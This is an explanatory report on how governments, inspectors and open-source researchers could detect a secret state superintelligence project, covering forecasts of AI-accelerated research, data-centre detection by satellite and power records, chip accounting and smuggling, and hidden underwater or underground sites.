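# Detecting a secret superintelligence project that is close to completion

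## What an outside body would have to find out

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets a slightly higher bar by comparing AI with the best humans. No developer has shown such a system to the public. Some very large companies are openly trying to build one, and a state could try in secret. A covert AI project is one whose builder hides its existence, size or purpose from outsiders. Other governments would want to know whether such a project exists, how close it is to working, and what its builders intend to do with the result.

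Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why a state could not ignore a rival's superintelligence project. The rival might hurry and lose control of its AI, which would put every other state at risk. If it kept control, it would gain a shortcut to all later military technology and so threaten its peers directly. They expect states to threaten one another's projects with sabotage, which requires that states can detect those projects.

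### Why the question is live in late 2026

Until recently, humans did most of the work of improving AI. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do that work, has begun to change the pace of improvement. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the developer Anthropic from the inside, using internal performance data, staffing figures and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train AI, did not explain the change. The team tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

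Doubling the pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers' labour much more than twofold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficient the training methods are. If only the methods speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need compute. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra's rough guess for today, now that researchers have used up some of the easier ideas, is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Better AI then speeds up research again, and a naive extrapolation of this loop reaches superintelligence within a year.

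Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts both the size of the effect and the conclusion. Under the assumptions of a similar model, even a sevenfold speed-up implies that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI that is very good at improving AI might still be slow to master other fields, where useful data takes time to collect.

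Forecasts have changed quickly and do not agree. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. The paper gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the superhuman researcher somewhat less than an even chance of arriving in 2027.

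*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a standing panel, gives a much later date. The median expert thought artificial general intelligence was 80% likely to arrive this century and, if it did, expected it in 2050; for superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, the year was 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's findings. The survey's definition of artificial general intelligence also covers only commercially available systems, so a secret one would not count, however capable.

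The recent record somewhat favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had greatly underestimated that progress, experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. But the people who now give some of the earliest dates have revised their forecasts in both directions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its date for the full automation of coding about three to five years later. As late as August 2026, its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the pace of progress that, by the group's own reading, METR's figures imply for November.

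These forecasters were arguing about companies that publish a good deal, although even those companies internally use unreleased models stronger than any outsiders can test. The uncertainty can only be greater for a covert project. Its detection window, the time between the first sign an outsider could notice and the project's completion, might be many years or a few months.

### Existence, nearness and purpose

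A government that accused a rival of secretly building a superintelligence to use against it would be judging that a project exists, that it is near completion, and that its purpose is hostile. Each judgement needs its own evidence, and it is easy to mistake proof of one for proof of another.

Whether a secret project exists is partly a physical question. In November 2026, *The Wire* (2026), a news digest from AI Forecast Ledger, carried a Bloomberg report that at least two Chinese data centres linked to a company called Megaspeed held some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, which the United States had not approved for export to China. The chips might have been answering customers' questions, training an ordinary commercial model or doing something more alarming, and counting them would not reveal which. Their presence is evidence of computing capacity, but it is weaker evidence of a project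 and much weaker evidence of a superintelligence project.

Nearness is how close a project is to a working superintelligence, in time or in remaining steps. The best evidence of it is inside the laboratory, and includes how the newest models score, how quickly the scores rise, and how much of the research the models now do themselves. METR saw a lot of this material at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. Even so, its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, according to Lorica, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. That range covers both a project where hardly anything has changed and one that may already have begun the last stage of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly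 uncertain about it.

Even a good spy might not be able to find out how close a project is to superintelligence, because the builder may not know either. For example, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just under two and allowed that the true figure might exceed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

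Single indicators are a worse guide to how close a project is to completion. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. The eightfold figure, the twelvefold figure from the staff polls and the twofold figure from METR all describe the same company in the same year, but a government would get quite different ideas of how much time it had depending on which one its spy obtained.

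A project's purpose depends on what people intend, and inspecting hardware reveals almost nothing about that. The same trained model can find software flaws for its owner to repair or to use in an attack. A government might also start a project because it fears falling behind, and decide what to do with the result only once it has one. Evidence of purpose therefore has to come mostly from orders, budgets, war plans and people who were present when decisions were made.

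Secrecy is poor evidence of hostility. Companies routinely keep results from competitors. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A ministry worried about theft would also keep results secret, even if its project were entirely defensive.

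A project's purpose seems to matter more for choosing a response than for judging the danger. A government can offer a careless builder technical help or a joint pause, but neither is much use with a builder who intends to attack. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, though, an accident in even a well-meant project endangers everyone, so learning that a project exists and is close to completion might be enough to justify alarm.

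Evidence that supports one judgement often does not support the next, and sometimes counts against it. A building site with its own power station is a strong sign that somebody wants a great deal of compute, but also a mild sign that they are not finished, since they presumably do not yet have the compute they want. Leaked test scores could show that a project is close to completion without revealing its purpose. A defector from a defence ministry might be able to describe the purpose exactly but have no idea whether the engineers are two months or ten years from finishing.

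### What a project needs, and how to measure it

A training run is a long computation that produces a model from data. It needs specialised chips, usually many thousands, with fast connections between them. The chips need a building, a large supply of electricity, and cooling on the same scale, because nearly all of the electricity turns into heat. The project also needs data, which leaves little physical trace, and staff, who can tell outsiders about it.

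Watchers use two units for the computing. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of them. An H100-equivalent is an amount of compute equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which makes it possible to compare sites that use different chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents, runs them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and gets 40% of their top speed, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The run then comes to

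100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. An outside body can use an estimate of a site's power to estimate its compute, but the result depends on which chips the site uses, because newer ones do more operations per watt.

Neither FLOP nor H100-equivalents measure how close a project is to superintelligence. Better methods, which Cotra calls compute multipliers, let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so a training run of a size that seemed harmless two years ago may not be harmless now. A count of H100-equivalents doesn't show whether the chips are connected well enough for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore propose limiting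 the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones could still generate text for users, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run.

Of the items on the list, Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect and can split one training run among several modest sites. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, and few factories can make them. Tracking works best if it starts early, because it misses chips that disappeared before it began.

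Two developments could reduce the other traces a project leaves. Automated AI research would let a project finish with fewer human researchers, so fewer people might defect or complain. Theft could spare a builder much of the early work. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights too, if an American company trained one in the near future. An outside body that looked only for an enormous first training run would miss a project that started from stolen weights.

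### Completeness and correctness

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. Verification has two parts, which nuclear inspectors have long called correctness and completeness. Correctness is assurance that a state uses what it declared in the way it said it would, and completeness is assurance that it left nothing relevant undeclared.

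Suppose a state declares ten data centres and promises that none of them will carry out a training run above an agreed size. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this by accounting for compute. Each site keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier re-runs a sample of the declared jobs on trusted machines. The site must then show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. They regard this as difficult even with access, partly because both sides would have to trust the machines used for the re-runs.

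Even if inspectors verified ten declared data centres perfectly, they would not know whether there was an eleventh. To find out, they would need some way to account for chips outside the declared sites, such as comparing the number of chips factories shipped with the number found at those sites. A covert project can exploit gaps in either check, by operating in an undeclared building or by running inside a declared one under a false description.

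### Who might be watching

A rival's intelligence service has the widest reach. It can use national technical means (a state's own remote collection, such as satellites and signals interception) and human intelligence (information from spies, defectors, whistleblowers and interviews), and it needs nobody's consent. But its target expects it to spy and tries to mislead it, and the service can rarely publish enough of what it knows to convince a third country.

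An international inspectorate for AI is so far only a proposal. Its staff would visit data centres by agreement, count chips, set up cameras and talk to employees. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that physical inspections could start immediately if states granted access, while most of the more technical methods they surveyed needed years of development. They also expected interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking a wide range of claims. Inspectors can see inside buildings, which satellites cannot, but they can enter only the rooms that the host opens. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic give some idea of what such work is like, including the host's right to redact the findings.

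Open-source researchers work from public material such as commercial satellite images, building permits, customs records, company accounts, job advertisements and scientific papers. They can publish their evidence so that others can correct it. They cannot intercept messages or enter a site, and they lose much of their material if a state orders its companies to stop publishing. In a hard case, their best contribution may be the location of a suspected site, which an intelligence service can then photograph every day or an inspectorate can ask to visit.

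### How much a sign is worth: an illustration

Any of these watchers can miss a real project or raise a false alarm about one that does not exist. How often they make these errors depends on the quality of their evidence and on how likely a project was to begin with, which people tend to forget. The numbers that follow are invented only to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a watcher starts out thinking that there is a 2% chance that a particular state has a covert project. Then a sign turns up, say an unexplained order for industrial cooling equipment. The watcher believes that such a sign would appear in 90% of real cases and in 5% of innocent ones. Imagine 1,000 situations like this. In 20 of them there is a real project, and 18 of those show the sign. The other 980 are innocent, and 49 of those show it too. That makes 67 situations with the sign, of which 18 are real:

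18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

The sign was eighteen times as common among real projects as among innocent cases. It raised the probability that the state had a secret project from 2% to 27%, so the state is still more likely than not to be innocent.

Suppose the watcher searches and finds nothing. If the search catches 90% of real projects, with the same 5% rate of false alarms, it misses 2 of the 20 and correctly raises no alarm on 931 innocent cases. The chance that a project exists falls to 2 in 933, about 0.2%. If the search catches only 30%, it misses 14, and the chance falls to 14 in 945, about 1.5%, which is only slightly below the 2% the watcher started with. How much reassurance an empty search gives therefore depends on the catch rate. That rate is hard to estimate because nobody is known to have caught such a project yet, and because its builder would study the search in order to defeat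 it.

A second sign that is as strong as the cooling order and independent of it would raise the probability from 27% to about 87%. A new high-voltage line to the same site would not be independent, because any large data centre needs both power and cooling, even one that streams films. If the line always comes with the cooling order, the watcher learns nothing new from it, and the probability should stay at 27%.

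All these figures concern only whether a project exists. Suppose the watcher also thinks that a project, if there is one, has a 25% chance of being near completion, and that a project near completion has a 50% chance of being hostile. The probability that a hostile project exists and is near completion is then 0.27 × 0.25 × 0.5, or a little over 3%. An official who opened a briefing about such a project with the 27% figure would be overstating the probability about eightfold.

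## Searching for one large hidden data centre

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a real project. Open-source researchers have tried to locate existing AI data centres, which gives some evidence of how often a search would find a single large one. Nearly all of these data centres belong to companies that were not hiding them, so the same methods would probably do no better at finding a hidden one.

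### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, staff start with leads from news stories, company announcements, social media posts and other databases. For example, a newspaper report first alerted them to new Amazon data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it because an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana looked the same.

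Three features in combination distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment around the building or on the roof (usually rectangular units with fans on top), a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation close by. Most of the generators run on diesel and pollute the air, so in the United States the owner normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, although this is less and less true of the largest sites.

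The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of size, because its capacity limits how much electricity the computers can draw. Epoch AI's staff count the cooling units and estimate what each can handle from the number and diameter of its fans. They then allow for heat from lighting and power supplies:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment itself uses. Dividing it by the power per chip gives the number of chips. The staff usually infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier and then convert the total to H100-equivalents.

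At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for one building with seven cooling towers. The cooling water flow stated in a permit comes to about 212 megawatts by standard conversions. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method goes wrong when someone misidentifies the equipment. The formula for cooling towers gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was implausibly high for its size, and the staff later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

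Repeated images can also show when a site starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia where land clearing began in October 2023. By June 2025 the first AI building was complete, and images showed coloured streaks on its cooling fans, which appear when fans are turning. In March 2026 water vapour was visible above that building's towers but not above a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front, and by August a third building was running. Epoch AI puts the campus at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. After land clearing began, outsiders had about 20 months to find the site before the first building started computing.

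But Huawei built openly. The land clearing followed an official ceremony, and a local government announcement later helped Epoch AI date the completion of another building. A covert builder would hold no ceremony and might make the building look like a factory.

### The share found so far

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) analysed how outsiders could enforce an international limit on AI development. It reported that Epoch AI had identified sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* treats one million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the same total.

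The share has since risen quickly. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts it at about 27% in July 2026, and Epoch AI put it at 46% on 3 December (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by compute is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

The total has risen too. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The figure of 20.2 million is for roughly the end of 2025. If the stock grew at the same rate as sales, it would be about 50 million by the end of 2026, and the 54% that Epoch AI has not located would be about 27 million. When Epoch AI had located 15%, the unlocated part was about 17 million. So the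 amount of unlocated compute has probably grown, even though the search has improved a great deal.

Most of that compute is presumably in ordinary places. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Its coverage is best in the United States, where local governments publish permits, but someone watching for foreign projects would most want to know about other countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted AI computing clusters from Epoch AI's data and told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage was limited and information about Chinese computing was opaque.

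Amazon's standard data centre lacks the main visual clue, obvious cooling fans on the outside, even though Amazon isn't trying to hide it. The building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space, but for now the builder of a secret data centre could copy it.

### Where each method fails

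Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a site must be before outsiders can't find it. Their best evidence on satellites comes from a program Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to classify data centres in satellite images. It identified every sampled site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

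The result is encouraging for large sites, but it covers only how often the program misses a data centre. Anyone searching a whole country would also need to know how often it raises a false alarm, and Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure for this. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, to take an invented number, searchers would have a thousand false leads to check in a country with a million large buildings.

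The next table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what a site looks like at each size. The training run is the largest one the site could complete in 100 days at 40% of its top speed.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Continuous power | Training run in 100 days | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | very large arrays of towers or chillers |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant |
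| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | ordinary air-conditioning units |

Satellites do well at 10,000 because the site's cooling equipment is unusually large for its building. Cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a site of this size is likely to have them, but its computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building is unusual enough to notice. At 100,000, the site has to get rid of ten times as much heat, which makes it harder to pass off as something else.

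A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents does not need cooling towers. The builder can instead use air-cooled chillers, long boxes on a roof or concrete pad that are also common at hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units are of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but only of the same exteriors, and a state can close its airspace to them.

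Investigators could also search electricity records, because a data centre, unlike most commercial buildings, draws nearly constant power day and night. A utility would certainly notice a constant 10 megawatts, but it has other customers with similar demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above this size worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants use power similarly. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. At 1 megawatt the candidates also include cold-storage warehouses and large hotels, and at 0.1 megawatts there are millions of candidates. The method also needs the utility's cooperation, which a rival government is unlikely to get, and it fails if the builder generates its own power.

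Images and electricity records are still more useful together than either is alone. Images would not expose a data centre that looks like a supermarket, but electricity records would if it drew 10 megawatts all night.

Two other methods seem less promising for a search. Intercepting communications reveals little, because the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between machines inside the site. The traffic that leaves the building is light and irregular, and the builder can cut it off. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so they can only help to check a site that is already suspected. People are a possible source of information about a site of any size, but a smaller site employs fewer of them and attracts less gossip.

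### When the builder hides the site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents that are not deliberately concealed, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think hiding a site of 100,000 would be difficult, though not impossible.

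The paper acknowledges that these numbers rest on little evidence. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis, which shows that a site of that size can be detected but not that smaller sites would escape a determined search. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than those published. Concealment could make detection harder, but the paper barely investigates what a skilled builder could do to hide a site, and it acknowledges that the uncertainty there is large. It also considers only specialised AI chips and leaves out legal and political obstacles to a search.

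The 10,000 figure will also change with the hardware, because satellites can spot a site by its cooling equipment once it has enough for 10 megawatts of heat. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, while Huawei's campus at Horinger uses about 2.1. A site could therefore hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents before passing 10 megawatts if its chips were as efficient as Colossus 2's, but fewer than 5,000 if it used Huawei's. This makes builders limited to less efficient chips easier to find, though each new generation of chips makes every builder a little harder to detect.

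How much the gap matters depends on how large a training run the watcher is worried about. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed international agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the speeds in the table, a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and satellites would probably miss it. A site of 10,000 would pass 10²⁵ in the same time, while a site of 100,000 would need about 290 days to pass 10²⁷. A satellite search is therefore almost useless for enforcing the strictest limit but fairly useful for enforcing the loosest.

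A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would also have only about 9% of the compute of Colossus 2. If superintelligence requires the largest sites in the world, nobody is likely to build it in the size range that Koopmanschap and Barten leave in doubt. But it is hard to be confident that it does, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. A builder might also start from stolen weights or spread the work over many small sites.

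### Counting chips instead of buildings

Another approach starts with the factories that make the chips. If outsiders know how many chips exist and can account for nearly all of them, any hidden site can be no larger than the remaining chips allow.

The first step is to estimate AI chip production. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates it from financial reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news coverage. Nvidia, the largest seller, discloses the most, and the estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. Most of the 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. The database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply the large majority of AI compute, but it omits some other makers.

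The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and Google alone has about a quarter. Altogether, in Koopmanschap and Barten's reading of the data, Epoch AI could name the owning company for 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. That leaves

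20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million.

About 1.12 million of these went to Chinese buyers, whom Epoch AI groups together, and about 3.36 million to everyone else.

Many of the 3.36 million have ordinary explanations. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists small cloud companies that specialise in AI, projects backed by non-American governments, firms that buy their own chips, and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of these cloud companies, probably owned more compute at the end of 2025 than the AI developer xAI, which had about 660,000 H100-equivalents by another Epoch AI estimate. If so, one well-known company could account for about a fifth of the 3.36 million.

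Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million and leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden site. A site would reach that size only if one builder had bought all of those chips and put them in the same place, and nothing suggests that this has happened. About as many chips would be unaccounted for with or without a secret project, because many buyers do not publish their purchases. As with the cooling order, these unaccounted chips therefore hardly change the probability that such a project exists.

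Some of the missing chips may not be in use yet. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when the seller delivers it, which may be to a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. Because sales are growing so fast, the chips waiting to be installed add up to a lot of compute. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

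Other chips in the remainder may not exist. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its category of other owners, which inflated that category by about a million H100-equivalents. That is as much as the entire remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten expect. Because the remainder is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, an error of 5% in the production total would be enough to double it or remove it.

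The bound also has a gap, because a chip's owner can be known while its location and use are not. Epoch AI had named owners for about five times as much compute as it had located. A government could take over chips that a domestic company bought openly, and the accounts would still balance. The bound works best against a builder who has to acquire chips in secret.

Even if the limit from chip accounting holds, it would allow a hidden site with a million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Colossus 2, the largest known site. Satellite images give a much tighter limit, because a site that size would need an enormous amount of cooling.

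### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling tests how well outsiders can track chips that someone is trying to hide. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute.

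Epoch AI reached this estimate using two methods. The first started from public allegations that chips had been diverted from legitimate supply chains, most of them in indictments and news reports. These allegations covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all from two cases. Epoch AI lowered the figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to allow for unnoticed smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second method started from the number of dealers in China and how much each might sell, and gave about 700,000. The two results overlap a good deal, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses about what reporters and investigators missed. For the first method, the share of smuggling that came to light might be anything from 10% to 80%.

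The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI based its second route partly on that work, so the two are not independent.

Some of the best evidence comes from comparing two sets of records. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The missing 50,000 are one of the two large cases in Epoch AI's list. Trade statistics can also disagree. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

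These chips are probably spread among many buyers rather than gathered in one secret building. Selling them is legal inside China, and in 2024 reporters found roughly 70 to 100 sellers, some of whom described orders of a few hundred chips. Most of the buyers were probably companies that wanted the chips for ordinary AI work. But Epoch AI assumes that the final users of about a fifth of smuggled chips arrange the import themselves, without going through dealers. A state agency that wanted chips for a covert project would presumably do the same, and reporters who talk to dealers would not hear of it.

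Smuggling also makes the records used to calculate the remainder less reliable. A smuggled chip is first recorded as a sale to an acceptable buyer, so it may still be counted among the chips with a known owner long after it has gone elsewhere. Outsiders eventually noticed several hundred thousand H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, but mostly after delivery, and a watcher with only a year or two to detect a project cannot wait for an indictment.

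### Underground and under the sea

A builder could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underwater. Underwater data centres already exist on a small scale. Microsoft ran one off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates them commercially. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a large model in one and whether anyone would notice.

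They expect a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents to draw 150 to 200 megawatts, including servers and networking. It would need 75 to 100 sealed steel pods spread over 2 to 9 hectares of seabed, each drawing 2 megawatts, compared with 0.24 megawatts for Microsoft's pod. Supplying the power would not be a serious problem, since undersea cables already carry far more. Cold seawater would also make cooling easier than on land.

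Repairs would be a serious problem under the sea. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would stop about twice an hour. A technician on land can unplug a faulty connection, clean it and plug it back in, but the operator of an undersea pod has to raise it or install enough spare equipment to work around every fault. Teague and colleagues think that a rich state could manage this if it accepted a large cost and a long delay, which makes sense only if secrecy matters more than speed.

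Once the pods were running, they would be very hard to find, because seawater absorbs so much heat. In the worst case that Teague and colleagues calculate, the pods release 200 megawatts into a narrow strip of water. Even then, a current of 0.17 metres per second would keep the warming below 0.3°C, which natural variation would hide. Currents off open coasts are usually much faster. A lake or sheltered inlet would be a poor hiding place, because the water there could warm by 0.7°C or more.

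Sound is a slightly better clue. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local power supply, and an underwater microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. That usually means placing the microphone inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so a watcher who heard a hum would still need a sonar survey to identify the source.

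Construction is much harder to hide. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and building the pods takes similar skills, so a watcher could monitor a short list of shipyards. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that the site would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can pick out those that stop broadcasting. Ships would also have to keep returning to raise and repair the pods. The watcher would lose much of this advantage if the state laid its cables before anyone started watching, or disguised them as part of a wind farm.

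Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would probably prefer to build underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory. Technicians can walk into a cavern, and the builder can generate power on site and pass off the digging as work on a mine or tunnel. A disguised factory is easier still, since trucks and workers arrive at factories every day. Both may be easier to detect than a seabed site once they are running. The computers produce the same heat anywhere, and on land it must escape through shafts, pipes or vents into air or water that someone can measure. Koopmanschap and Barten add that vibration sensors are especially useful for detecting underground sites, although the builder can dampen the vibration and the watcher first has to know roughly where to put the sensors.

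For all three kinds of site, the best time to look is probably while the builder is still digging, buying and installing. A state that starts watching only after it becomes worried about a rival's progress may have missed the most visible part of the work.

### Knowing the site but not its purpose

Epoch AI notes that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses the chips or how much of the site each user has, because rental agreements are often secret. At Horinger, where the images are good and Huawei has published a lot, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, could establish that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. They thought it probably served many users, but nobody could tell from counting cooling fans whether one of those users is a military laboratory.

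Military construction is even more ambiguous. In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China was building a complex on roughly 1,500 acres south-west of Beijing. Satellite images showed deep excavations, and current and former American officials said that US intelligence expected a wartime command centre with hardened bunkers. A command centre of that size would need many computers, along with power and cooling for them, so chillers and a substation would be expected whether or not it also housed a large AI project. More frequent photographs might show how much heat the complex gives off, but not what the computers inside are doing.

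## Searching for a training run spread over many small sites

A secret project could try to hide from satellites by splitting its training run among many small data centres. Satellite searches probably miss sites of about 1,000 H100-equivalents, so they might never detect a run split among a hundred of those or thousands of smaller ones. Until a few years ago this was not much of a concern, because the chips in a training run had to exchange data too quickly to sit in different buildings, but newer training methods have loosened that constraint.

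### How distributed training works

In ordinary training, every chip works on the same version of the model. Each takes a different batch of text and calculates how the model's numbers should change to predict that text better. The chips then pool their changes, update the model and start the next step. A step usually lasts between a second and a few tens of seconds, and in each one the chips exchange an amount of data about as large as the model.

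Suppose a model has 91 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each. One full set of changes to them is 182 gigabytes, which would take about four hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second household connection. A run has many thousands of steps, so sending a full set at every step would take years.

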